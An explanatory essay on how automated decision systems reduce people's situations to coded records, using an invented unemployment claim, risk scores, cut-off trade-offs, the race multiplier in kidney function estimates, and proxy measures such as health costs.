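# Reducing people's situations to coded data, and the role of human intervention in automated decisions

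## How automated decisions about people are made

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, a defendant is released before trial, or an insurer pays for an operation. The software works from a record of everything about the case that someone has written down in a form the system can read. The record may include ticked boxes, codes, dates and amounts, and in newer systems, scanned letters or conversation transcripts.

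Critics object that a record leaves out facts that the right decision depends on, so a system can apply its rules correctly and still treat someone wrongly. The usual remedy is to have a person make the decision, check it or hear an appeal. Researchers have run tests in courts, hospitals and benefit offices to see whether that person catches the errors.

### One claim, from interview to letter

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes the work involved in deciding a US unemployment insurance claim. A worker tells the state agency how and why the job ended. An adjudicator, the official who rules on eligibility, checks whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and whether the job ended through no fault of the worker's own. Some people who resigned can still meet the second condition, for instance because they had to care for a sick relative. The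 agency also asks the employer for its account, and if the two accounts differ, the adjudicator has to go back to the worker, the employer or both. Either side can appeal to an administrative law judge. If all goes smoothly, the first payment arrives in two to three weeks.

The following claim is invented but follows that procedure closely. Ana Novak worked the early shift at a food warehouse for three years. In March her father came home from hospital after a stroke and could not be alone in the mornings, so she asked her supervisor for a later shift. The supervisor said no, and neither of them wrote down the conversation. She resigned and claimed unemployment benefit.

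Novak tells all this to a caseworker in a telephone interview. The state legislature has decided that people who resign qualify only if they had good cause, so the caseworker has to ask why she left. Staff in the agency's policy unit chose the form's questions and permitted answers some years ago. Code 31 stands for "resigned, family care", but the form accepts it only with a doctor's letter, which the hospital has not sent yet. The caseworker therefore enters code 30, "resigned, personal reasons". This puts Novak in the same category as people who left because they were bored. A category is a class within which the system treats all cases alike on a given point. The form has no box for the later shift she asked for, so her request is an unrecorded fact, meaning one that bears on the right decision but is missing from the record.

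The software now computes a score, a number that here estimates how likely the claim is to fail. A contractor's statisticians built it from the agency's past claims. They picked three items in the record and gave more weight to those that went most often with a refusal:

score = 3 × (code 30) + 1 × (no supporting document) + 1 × (earlier claim within five years)

Novak has 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 points. In the past, staff refused 62 of every 100 claims with four points. The head of the agency has set the cut-off for refusal at four, so the software refuses her claim and fills in a letter template that the agency's lawyers drafted. Novak reads in the letter that she left work "without good cause". With the doctor's letter and code 31, she would have had no points, and the agency would have paid her.

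Statistics alone cannot settle where the cut-off belongs. If the head of the agency moved it to five, Novak would get her money, and so would everyone else with four points, including the 62 in 100 whom staff used to refuse. A lower cut-off produces more false positives, which are sound claims that the score flags, and fewer false negatives, which are unsound claims that it misses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, note the same trade-off in predictions of reoffending. They ask whether the threshold for high risk should be 20%, 35%, or a lower figure for violent crimes only, and conclude that the answer is a value judgement.

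### Rules, scores and language models

Novak's agency used a statistical score. It could have done the same job with rules alone or with a language model, but the method affects what can go wrong.

In rule-based software, officials write the conditions and programmers turn them into code, such as "if the reason for leaving is code 30 and the file holds no document, refuse." The same inputs always give the same output, and anyone who has the rules can retrace the result. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes such a system in Catalonia for households that cannot pay their energy bills. The energy company notifies the municipality, a civil servant uploads the details, and the software gathers income and household data from several administrations, checks them against fixed criteria and produces a report on whether the company must keep a basic supply running. Writing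 such rules takes much interpretation. Ho and colleagues cite a figure of 3,600 separate requirements for assessing unemployment eligibility. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of payroll tax software, where the legal wording keeps changing and differs between jurisdictions, so programmers need specialists in the field to help them turn the law into code.

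A statistical score is based on past cases instead of the text of the law. In its simplest form, it is a weighted checklist like Novak's. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many US courts use when deciding whether to release someone before trial, has nine factors. Its developers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. Machine learning automates more of the work. The program tries many formulas on past cases and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error.

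During the pandemic, Wisconsin used machine learning to work through a backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims. With Google, it trained a model on about four million claims that staff had already decided. The model gave each stalled claim a "confidence score", and the system then either released the payment or left the claim for staff. The backlog was gone within a month, but Ho and colleagues estimate that the tool accounted for less than a quarter of the holds the agency lifted over the six months of its use. The state had also hired more than 1,300 extra staff. The head of the unemployment division said the AI "made no mistakes", but state auditors found projected weekly error rates of between 5.5% and 26.8%.

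Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in ordinary text and produce text. If the agency had recorded Novak's interview, a language model could pick out the refused shift change from the transcript. Nevada has used generative AI, which includes language models, to gather the data on an unemployment claim and recommend an outcome. It also contracted with Google for a tool that analyses hearing transcripts and evidence in appeals and recommends a ruling. The tool reportedly takes five minutes to do work that used to take several hours.

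### What is in use in 2026

Criminal courts in the United States rely mostly on checklists. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most risk tools now in use come from classical statistics and predate the machine-learning boom. COMPAS, the commercial tool that dominates public debate about biased algorithms, seems to be close to a simple weighted sum, though its owner publishes little about it. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which courts and probation services in many countries use, dates from the 1990s, and researchers chose the form of its calculation based on theory and earlier studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working machine-learning tool, which belongs to Pennsylvania's parole board. One likely reason machine learning is rare is that these tools use few inputs (age, criminal history, pending charges, employment), so a complicated method would find little that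 a simple one would miss.

Risk tools are common. Petis (2026), of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, lists 24 states, including Hawaii, that use them before trial. *National Tools*, an undated count, lists the PSA in at least five whole states and 59 counties, and COMPAS in only 11 counties. Officials also use risk tools for decisions other than bail. *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a list from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, includes tools for planning programmes in jail and prison, deciding on discretionary release, and setting levels of supervision on probation.

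Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use, at 73%, was software that writes the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. In those hospitals, a language model helps write the record on which later decisions are based. Hospitals also used AI to predict the course or risks of an inpatient's illness (70%) and to recommend treatments (41%). According to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, private insurance plans within Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, already use AI in prior authorisation, the approval that a doctor must obtain before a treatment.

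The OECD finds that welfare agencies use AI mainly for chatbots, back-office processing and fraud detection, and that predictive scoring is still uncommon across its member countries. Much of this software plays no part in deciding who is entitled to benefits. In 2024, the document-reading platform at Kela, Finland's social security institution, processed over 16 million attachments to benefit applications, but it only converts, reads and sorts them. In some places, fixed rules do decide entitlement. By May 2024, 48 US states could determine eligibility for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, in real time when someone applied, and in 28 of them the process was mostly automatic.

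### Where a person can stand

An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the case. In decision support, the system sends its output to a person, who makes the decision. Novak's refusal was automated. If the software had sent her file and her four points to an adjudicator to decide, it would have been providing decision support.

Decisions about people often combine automated screening with human judgment. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to screen requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first instalment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model uses the claim data to estimate the probability of fraud. Requests above a threshold go to staff for review (reported in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*). An official looks at all the available information and approves or declines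 the request. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the official sees no risk rating and does not know that the model sent the case, and the department mixes in a control group of other requests to guard against reviewer bias.

DWP says that no automated decision-making takes place, but the same document mentions requests that are "approved automatically". Those are automated decisions in the sense just defined, though favourable ones. Wisconsin's tool could likewise release a payment, and officials stressed that it never led to a denial. This arrangement reserves human attention for the people who stand to lose something, but those whom the British model flags and an official then approves still wait a median of one day longer for their money.

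Novak's claim could have met a person at four points:

- The caseworker fills in the record. A caseworker who held the claim open until the hospital's letter came could have entered code 31, and nothing further down the line would have gone wrong.
- An adjudicator decides with the score as advice. The adjudicator sees the four points and the file, can telephone Novak, and may pay her anyway. Such a departure from the system's recommendation is an override. US judges with a PSA score in front of them are in this position.
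- An official approves outputs. The software has already drafted the refusal, along with the rest of that morning's letters, and the official signs it or stops it. Medicare has run a pilot called WISeR on similar lines in six states since January 2026: private companies may use AI to review requests for certain procedures, but a clinician must review every denial, as Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports. A former deputy director at the US Department of Labor worried, about Nevada's tool, that with a backlog to clear "you just have to check a box".
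- A judge hears an appeal. Novak can now explain about the shift, and the judge can question the supervisor. This depends on her appealing at all.

Human intervention is the general term for all of these roles. Human review means only a person's examination of an individual case after a system has produced an output on it, so it does not cover the caseworker at the start. Whether a role satisfies the law is a separate question, and a signature alone may not be enough.

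### Why organisations adopt these systems

Volume is the most obvious reason agencies automate decisions. According to the National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions Overview 2024-25* (2025), the number of people in Great Britain receiving a pension or benefit rose from about 20.2 million in February 2019 to 24.0 million six years later. Early in the pandemic, new unemployment claims in US states ran at 11 to 33 times their usual level. Minnesota's agency had 1,500 employees and calculated that it needed about 4,000. Hiring could not close such a gap quickly, because adjudicators need six to eight weeks of training and the colleagues who train them fall behind on their own cases.

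Automation is also meant to save money and staff time. DWP expects one of its modernisation programmes to save £2.38 for every £1 spent and to let it manage with fewer staff by 2032–33, and Kela estimates that its document platform saved 38 person-years of work in 2024. Automation does not always bring such savings. After Connecticut introduced a bot to prepare food-assistance renewals, decisions took longer on average; officials thought that undertrained staff mistrusted the bot's work and repeated it. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the British advances model has directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that it flagged and staff then rejected. DWP rates the model as about three times better than random selection at finding fraud risk, but the savings could still be small if other controls already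 stop most of the fraud.

Organisations also want similar cases to get similar decisions. Before Catalonia had its shared system, its municipalities applied the energy law differently because the regulation was unclear and they lacked guidance. Another aim is to make fewer mistakes. In an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) page, a British junior minister said that AI would help staff "get more decisions right first time". In the US, states met the federal quality standard for unemployment decisions only 52% of the time between 2010 and 2019, and 45% of food assistance refusals in 2023 were wrong or procedurally defective.

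## What a coded record leaves out

Software can prevent many of the wrong decisions that come from carelessness, as when an adjudicator misreads a date or applies last year's rule. Ana Novak's refusal was wrong because nothing in the record showed why she had good cause to leave, not because anyone was careless.

### Bits and categories

The policy unit determined what Novak's record would leave out when it decided which questions to put on the form and which answers to allow. The loss doesn't come from reducing a life to ones and zeros, as people often complain, since enough binary digits, or bits, can store a text, a photograph or a voice as finely as anyone wants. Suppose Novak's interview lasted 40 minutes. A recording at ordinary telephone quality, 64,000 bits a second, would take up about 154 million bits, or 19 megabytes, and keep every hesitation. Code 30 takes up only seven bits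 if the form has no more than 128 codes, but the agency could easily have stored the whole recording.

Even the recording would be incomplete, because it would include Novak's account of the talk with her supervisor but not what the supervisor remembers. If the software cannot process audio, the recording does not affect the result.

Coding assigns each person's situation one of a fixed set of records, and many different situations can receive the same record. The software's decision depends only on the record, so two people with the same record get the same decision, however much their situations differ.

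Novak's score uses three yes-or-no items, which allow eight different records. If the agency handles 100,000 claims a year, at least one record must describe 12,500 or more of them. Adding up the points reduces the eight records to six possible scores. For example, a claimant with code 30 and no document has four points, and so does one with code 30, a document and an earlier claim. The cut-off then reduces the six scores to two outcomes.

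Merging different situations into one record does no harm when the differences are irrelevant to the decision, as claimants' eye colour would be. A coding is good enough for a decision if all the situations that share a record deserve the same answer. The same coding can therefore be good enough for one purpose and poor for another. Codes 30 and 31, for example, work well for counting resignations.

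### What a person sees and the system does not

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this with a notation they developed for criminal courts. The system and the judge both try to predict an outcome, for instance whether the defendant will be arrested again. X stands for what the system has on record, such as age, charges and criminal history. U stands for facts that the system lacks but a judge may notice; their examples are expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo. ε stands for noise, meaning cues that sway a person although they carry little or no information, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue.

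system's prediction = f(X)

person's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

The letters f and g stand for how each of them turns information into a prediction.

In Novak's claim, X is code 30, no document and no earlier claim. U includes the stroke and the refused shift. ε might include her ringing at ten to five or sounding irritable. The main reason to involve a person is that they can find out about U, and the main reason to hesitate is that ε can influence them. The notation doesn't show which matters more in a given office. It also allows for a person who knows more than the system but decides worse because they give the recorded facts the wrong weight.

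The line between U and ε is not sharp. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count remorse as information (U) and demeanour as noise (ε), but a judge mostly infers remorse from demeanour. What belongs in U also depends on the system. If a language model finds the refused shift in an interview transcript and passes it to the rule, that fact moves from U to X.

### A thousand identical records

Unrecorded facts put a lower limit on a system's errors. For example, 1,000 claims might have exactly the same record, yet someone who knew all the facts would refuse 700 and grant 300 for a reason that appears nowhere in the record.

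A rule that uses only the record has to treat all 1,000 alike. If it refuses them all, it makes 300 errors. If it grants them all, it makes 700. It could also pick at random, refusing each claim with probability q. The expected number of errors is then

300q + 700(1 − q) = 700 − 400q

which is smallest when q = 1, so refusing everyone is still the best the rule can do. Refusing a random 70%, which may look fairer because it matches the true proportion, produces 420 errors on average.

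A more sophisticated method using the same records would not lower the minimum of 300 errors. Wisconsin trained its model on about four million past claims. Training on ten times as many would give a more exact estimate of the 70%, but the rule would still make 300 errors here. To find the minimum for a whole caseload, one counts the claims under each possible record that deserve the less common answer, then adds up the counts. Dividing the total by the number of claims gives the error rate that statisticians call the Bayes error.

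A better record lowers the minimum number of errors. Suppose the agency adds a box for "asked the employer for a change before leaving", and that 280 of the 300 claimants with sound claims tick it, along with 20 of the other 700. A rule that grants the 300 claims with a tick and refuses the 700 without one makes 20 errors in each group, for a total of 40 instead of 300. But someone has to ask the question and check the answers, and once claimants know what the box does, they have a reason to tick it even if they didn't ask for a change.

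An official who works only from the same record is subject to the same floor, because they cannot tell the 300 from the 700. Telephoning the claimants may allow the official to distinguish them.

### Who chooses the categories

Somebody designed the form in the example. The best-known study of how categories are made is *Sorting Things Out* (1999) by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, which examines cases including the international classification of diseases and the racial classification of apartheid South Africa. It argues that every category favours some point of view and leaves another out. Once an organisation has built a classification into its forms and procedures, people stop noticing that anyone chose it.

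Bowker and Star's harshest case was South Africa, where officials assigned each person to a race, which determined where that person could live and whom they could marry. Officials sometimes put members of the same family in different classes. Bowker and Star used the word "torque" for the strain on people whose lives do not fit their assigned class.

Their book also describes a group of nurses in Iowa who wanted their work to be categorized. Hospital accounts did not show much of what nurses did, and work without a code was easy to cut, so the group drew up a list of nursing tasks with a code for each. They also had to decide how much detail to include, because managers can use a detailed list to control nurses' work. Leaving something out of a classification can hurt people too, so the critique cannot simply be that categories are bad.

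Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, examine the racial categories that researchers use to test algorithms for bias. In one well-known test, the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and relied on the sheriff's office for each defendant's race. One of ProPublica's authors told Hanna and her colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. The sociologist Pamela Oliver also pointed out to them that a person's race can be recorded differently within a single jurisdiction. A test for bias may therefore depend on racial classifications that nobody can fully explain.

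Hanna and colleagues also use the philosopher Ian Hacking's phrase "making up people" to describe how institutions create a kind of person by classifying people. Hacking also argued that people who learn how others have classified them may change how they behave, and that the category then has to change too.

Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), applies the argument to machine learning. Birhane writes that human behaviour is ambiguous and depends on context, and that researchers habitually reduce it to a single representation. The thesis concludes that precise prediction of complex behaviour is impossible in principle, and that people at the margins of society are harmed most when systems fail. The claim about precision may well be right, but it weakens the case for risk scores less than it seems to, because an imprecise score, such as one that is right about 62 claims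 in 100, may still be better than a guess. The point about the single representation is stronger, because whatever the representation omits is missing from every decision that uses it.

The critics claim that someone chose the categories, that the choice affects every later decision, and that classification changes the people classified. Two ordinary examples show how far each claim holds.

Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, using equations that adjust for sex because women have less muscle on average. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces one of these equations, Cockcroft-Gault, to a study of 249 men in hospital in Canada in the 1970s. Its developers suggested multiplying the result by 0.85 for women, based on earlier work. Doctors still use the equation for cancer drugs. On a form with only male and female boxes, a patient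 whose estimate is 60 with the male box ticked would get 51 with the female box ticked. Both numbers may be off for a patient taking gender-affirming hormones, which alter muscle mass.

Someone chose these boxes and the multiplier, and that choice affects every estimate. It may also affect other decisions. If a clinic uses the same box to decide whom to invite for cervical screening, a trans man registered as male will not be invited. A third box would let some patients describe themselves more accurately, but the equation has no multiplier for it, so the laboratory would still have to choose one of the original two. The example gives little support to the idea that classification changes people. A patient might tick whichever box leads to the right care, but that changes only the record.

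When a doctor suspects pneumonia but has not confirmed it, the diagnosis code in the patient's record can depend on where the patient was treated. Under the official US coding guidelines, if the patient was admitted to hospital and the diagnosis is still "suspected" at discharge, the coder generally enters pneumonia as though it were established. If the patient only visited a clinic, the coder must enter the symptoms instead, such as a cough and fever. This difference makes some sense for billing, because a hospital does much the same work for a suspected pneumonia as for a confirmed one, but it makes the codes less suitable for a researcher counting cases of pneumonia or a program predicting who will fall ill again.

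Classification in medical records changes behaviour, mainly among the people who fill them in. Doctors learn which words lead to payment, and hospitals employ specialists to find those words.

In both examples, the category suits its original purpose reasonably well. Most of the trouble starts when someone applies it to a case its designers did not have in mind or uses it for another decision. Critics can therefore check who wrote the category, what decision it was written for, and whether it is now used for a different one.

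### Cut-offs

Many categories are made by dividing a continuous measure at a cut-off. The table uses invented numbers to show how three cut-offs would affect 1,000 claims at Novak's agency, of which 760 are sound and 240 are not. The numbers are based on the assumption that staff were right to refuse 62 of every 100 claims with four points.

| Refuse at or above | Claims refused | Sound claims refused (false positives) | Unsound claims paid (false negatives) | Total errors |
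|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 300 | 135 | 75 | 210 |
| 4 points | 150 | 45 | 135 | 180 |
| 5 points | 50 | 7 | 197 | 204 |

Reducing both kinds of error at once takes a better score, which usually means a better record.

A cut-off of four gives the fewest errors, but it may not be the best choice if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose refusing a sound claim does r times as much harm as paying an unsound one. Raising the cut-off from four to five would mean paying 38 more sound claims and 62 more unsound ones, so it is worth doing only if 38r is more than 62, that is, if r is above about 1.6. Lowering it to three would mean refusing 90 more sound claims and 60 more unsound ones, which is worth doing only if r is below about 0.67. An official who leaves the cut-off at four is acting as if r were between about 0.67 and 1.6, perhaps without having thought about it.

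Statisticians can use past cases to fill in the table but not to find r, which depends on how one compares a family's missed rent with a loss of public money. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against judging a tool by its share of correct predictions. If fewer than 5% of the people arrested go on to reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is useless, even though it is right more than 95% of the time.

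Cutting a measure in two also discards information. Suppose a researcher replaces each person's exact value on a bell-shaped measure with "above average" or "below average". The correlation between the exact value and the label is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Squaring it gives about 0.64, so the label keeps about 64% of the information that a simple linear analysis would use. A study that uses the label needs roughly 157 people to detect a weak relationship as reliably as a study of 100 people with exact values. Uneven splits discard more information. A label that separates only the top tenth from everyone else keeps about 34%.

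Patrick Royston, Douglas Altman and Willi Sauerbrei argued against this practice in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (2006). They wrote for medical researchers, who often split age or a blood value into two groups to make results easier to present. They showed that the split considerably reduces statistical power, and that searching the data for the "optimal" cutoff also introduces serious bias.

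Their objection applies to the inputs of a score more than to its final cut-off. An agency has to either pay a claim or refuse it, so the final score needs a cut-off, but the inputs don't. Novak's score adds a point for an earlier claim within five years, so a claim from four years and eleven months ago adds the full point, while one from five years and one month ago adds nothing. The score could have used the number of months since the earlier claim instead.

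### The race multiplier in kidney medicine

For more than 20 years, American medicine combined a contested category with a strict cut-off, which kept some Black patients from building up time on the transplant list.

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter in a minute. Measuring it directly requires infusing a tracer and collecting blood and urine at set times, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product. The more creatinine in the blood, the lower the estimate. Creatinine comes largely from muscle, and muscular people produce more of it, so the equations adjust for age and sex.

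In 1999, a widely used equation for estimating kidney function (GFR) added race. It was based on a study of diet and kidney disease with 1,628 patients, in which Black participants had more creatinine than white participants with the same measured GFR, age and sex. The equation's developers attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, citing studies that Mohottige and colleagues consider badly flawed. Study staff had assigned each patient's ethnicity by skin colour, and the analysis counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 others as white. The equation multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.21. Its 2009 successor used 1.159, because measured GFR in its data was on average 15.9% higher among Black participants than among others with the same creatinine, age and sex.

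The cut-off came from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US transplant list. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, quotes the rule for adults. Waiting time starts at registration if the patient's GFR is already 20 millilitres a minute or less, when it later falls to that level, or on the day the patient begins regular dialysis, whichever comes first. Waiting time is one of the main factors that decide who gets the next kidney.

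Take two patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine, whose estimate before any adjustment for race is 18. The patient who is not Black qualifies. For the Black patient, the laboratory calculates

18 × 1.159 = 20.9

and the patient does not qualify. The same thing happened to anyone whose unadjusted estimate lay between 17.3 (which is 20 ÷ 1.159) and 20. If a patient's kidneys lose two points a year, to pick a plausible figure, getting from 20 down to 17.3 takes about 16 months. During that time the patient built up no waiting time unless dialysis began first.

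The national record could not show any of this, because the OPTN collects an estimate only if it is 20 or less. The field was empty for a patient at 20.9, just as it was for one with healthy kidneys.

The multiplier mattered at other cut-offs too. Doctors diagnose moderate or worse chronic kidney disease when the estimate falls below 60. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that dropping the multiplier would put 981,038 more Black adults below that cut-off, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%.

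### Replacing the equation

The people who introduced the adjustment seem to have meant no harm. David Jones, a Harvard historian of medicine, told The Markup for *Is the patient Black?* (2025) that many race-adjusted tools began as "a well-intentioned progressive effort to do well by Black patients". He thinks their makers did not check carefully enough how the tools worked in practice.

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the use of race in estimating kidney function. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that after ten months of work, the task force recommended that every US laboratory immediately adopt a new equation, refitted to the data without race. The OPTN banned race-based estimates for its purposes from July 27, 2022. Adoption has been slower elsewhere, and McGovern (2026),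 in *From Equation to Equity*, still describes it as uneven across health systems.

The evidence on whether the new equation is more accurate is mixed. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review, cites one study in which the refitted equation placed patients in the right disease stage about as often as before, with a modest bias remaining. A second study found that removing race from creatinine equations made them more biased and less accurate. *CYSTATIN C*, a review about diabetes, reports that the 2021 equation slightly underestimates kidney function in Black people and overestimates it in everyone else. A white patient may therefore now reach the cut-off of 20 a little late.

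These results mean that the race box did carry some information about averages in American data, though nobody has established why. The averages applied poorly outside the United States. Mohottige and colleagues report that equations with the multiplier substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African descent living in Europe, and performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana. Even a multiplier that is right on average for one study population can be wrong for a particular patient, and an error of three points was enough for a patient to lose a year or more.

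A better measurement can avoid the dispute. Doctors can also estimate GFR from cystatin C, another substance in the blood, and in the studies that the review of equations cites, race made no difference to how accurate those estimates were. In the notation, whatever the race box crudely stood for belongs to U, and a second blood test puts some of it into X.

### Giving back the waiting time

A new equation helps future patients but doesn't restore waiting time that others have already lost. From January 5, 2023, the OPTN therefore required every kidney transplant programme to check its list within a year for Black patients whose waiting time the old equation had delayed. To qualify, a patient needed evidence of an earlier estimate that was above 20 with the multiplier and at or below 20 without it. The programme then asked the OPTN to backdate the patient's waiting time.

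After the first year, 13,528 patients had corrected waiting times, according to Howell's *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (2024). The number had reached 21,119 by June 2025, according to a JAMA Internal Medicine study covered by HealthDay (2026). The median patient gained 1.7 years of waiting-time credit, and together the patients gained 51,061 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of them had received a kidney by June 2025.

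Some of those patients would have had a transplant anyway, so the researchers estimated the policy's effect by comparing the trend in transplant rates before and after it began. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy started and then declined slowly. Among all other candidates, the rate did not change significantly at the start and then declined at the same pace. This makes it less likely that a general change in transplantation caused the rise. It also suggests that the correction did not noticeably reduce other patients' chances.

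Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Some were never eligible, because they learned of their kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis and had no earlier estimates to correct. Others probably were eligible but could not prove it. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, followed 274 Black patients at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago whom the national list had identified as candidates for a correction:

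- 109 got time back, 2.7 years on average and 21 years in one case.
- 104 had no qualifying laboratory result that the hospital could find.
- 26 had already had a transplant.
- 26 were no longer on the list.
- 9 had died.

The missing results may well exist somewhere. Patients have blood tests in emergency departments, family practices and commercial laboratories, and a transplant centre often cannot see those records. By January 2024, all 230 active programmes had formally confirmed that they had searched their lists and submitted every correction due. A programme could confirm this truthfully and still have missed patients whose evidence was in another hospital's files.

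The correction also depends on the race recorded for each candidate. In *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, a briefing for the OPTN board, Poff (2025) explains that a programme will not assess a candidate it has registered as white. If a clinic once applied the multiplier to that person, the error stays. Commenters on the OPTN's plans worried particularly about patients of mixed ethnicity. Since September 2025, programmes have had to keep written procedures for confirming each new candidate's race and for searching for old test results, and they must tell patients whether they found any.

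Some patients have gone to court. In February 2026, a federal judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran to proceed with a discrimination suit against the United Network for Organ Sharing, the contractor that ran the transplant waitlist (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*). Similar adjustments remain elsewhere in medicine. According to a March 2025 count cited by The Markup, 42 risk calculators and guidance on 15 medications still used race or ethnicity. One common lung test uses a different normal lung capacity for Black patients, which makes it harder for them to get onto a transplant list.

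## Measuring one thing in place of another

Ana Novak's score has another fault, which a longer form would not fix. The agency wants to know whether a claim is sound, but the contractor's statisticians had no record of which past claims were sound. They had a list of claims that staff had refused, so they built the score to predict refusals. Past refusals are therefore a proxy for unsound claims, which means they are measured in place of the thing that matters. If staff used to refuse carers too readily, a high score may only mean that staff would have made the same mistake again. Wisconsin's model, which also learned from past decisions, had the same weakness.

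A proxy is recorded in the file and may be accurate, but people take it to mean something it doesn't. This is a different problem from a fact missing from the file, such as Novak's request for a later shift. Adding a question to the form can capture a missing fact, but if a score predicts the wrong thing, more questions only help it predict that thing more accurately.

### How to check a measurement

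Psychologists and political scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply methods from these fields to software that makes decisions about people. They call the thing to be measured a construct, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. To measure a construct, researchers choose something observable and a formula that links it to the construct. This choice is called the operationalisation. The simplest operationalisation of socioeconomic status is a person's income, but this measure ranks an artist with a large inheritance and few sales too low.

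Even a simple measurement contains some error:

measured value = true value + error

Proxies tend to have errors that do not cancel out and that are larger for some groups. If someone measures a person's height many times with a good ruler, the errors fall on both sides and the average comes close to the true height. On dating websites, however, men and women both overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would give a very precise but wrong answer, with a larger error for men than for women.

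Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from construct validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. They divide construct validity into seven aspects. Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the result stay the same if nothing has changed? | A respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. |
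| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A measure of socioeconomic status should put a chief executive above a barista. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
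| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up something else? | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that are not part of it? | Measured height should give some idea of weight. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support substantive theories about the construct? | People of lower status tend to have worse health, and a measure of status should show this. |
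| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Schools that judged teachers by pupils' test scores encouraged them to teach to the test. |

These tests have no pass mark and some of them overlap, but they catch faults that the usual test in machine learning misses. Programmers typically hold back some past cases and see how well the program predicts them. If the program was trained on refusals, the held-back cases are also refusals, so the test measures only how well the program predicts refusals.

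A reliability test can take very little work. The British benefit Universal Credit at one time counted a claimant's income over a month that started when they submitted their claim. If someone was paid £1,000 on March 30 and £1,000 on April 29, both wages could fall within one such month, and the system would treat them as earning £2,000 a month and cut their benefit. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have found the problem by moving the start date and checking whether the income changed.

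### Health care costs as a measure of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. They had unusually good access to its inputs, its scores and data on what later happened to the patients.

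The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the hospital asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

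At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

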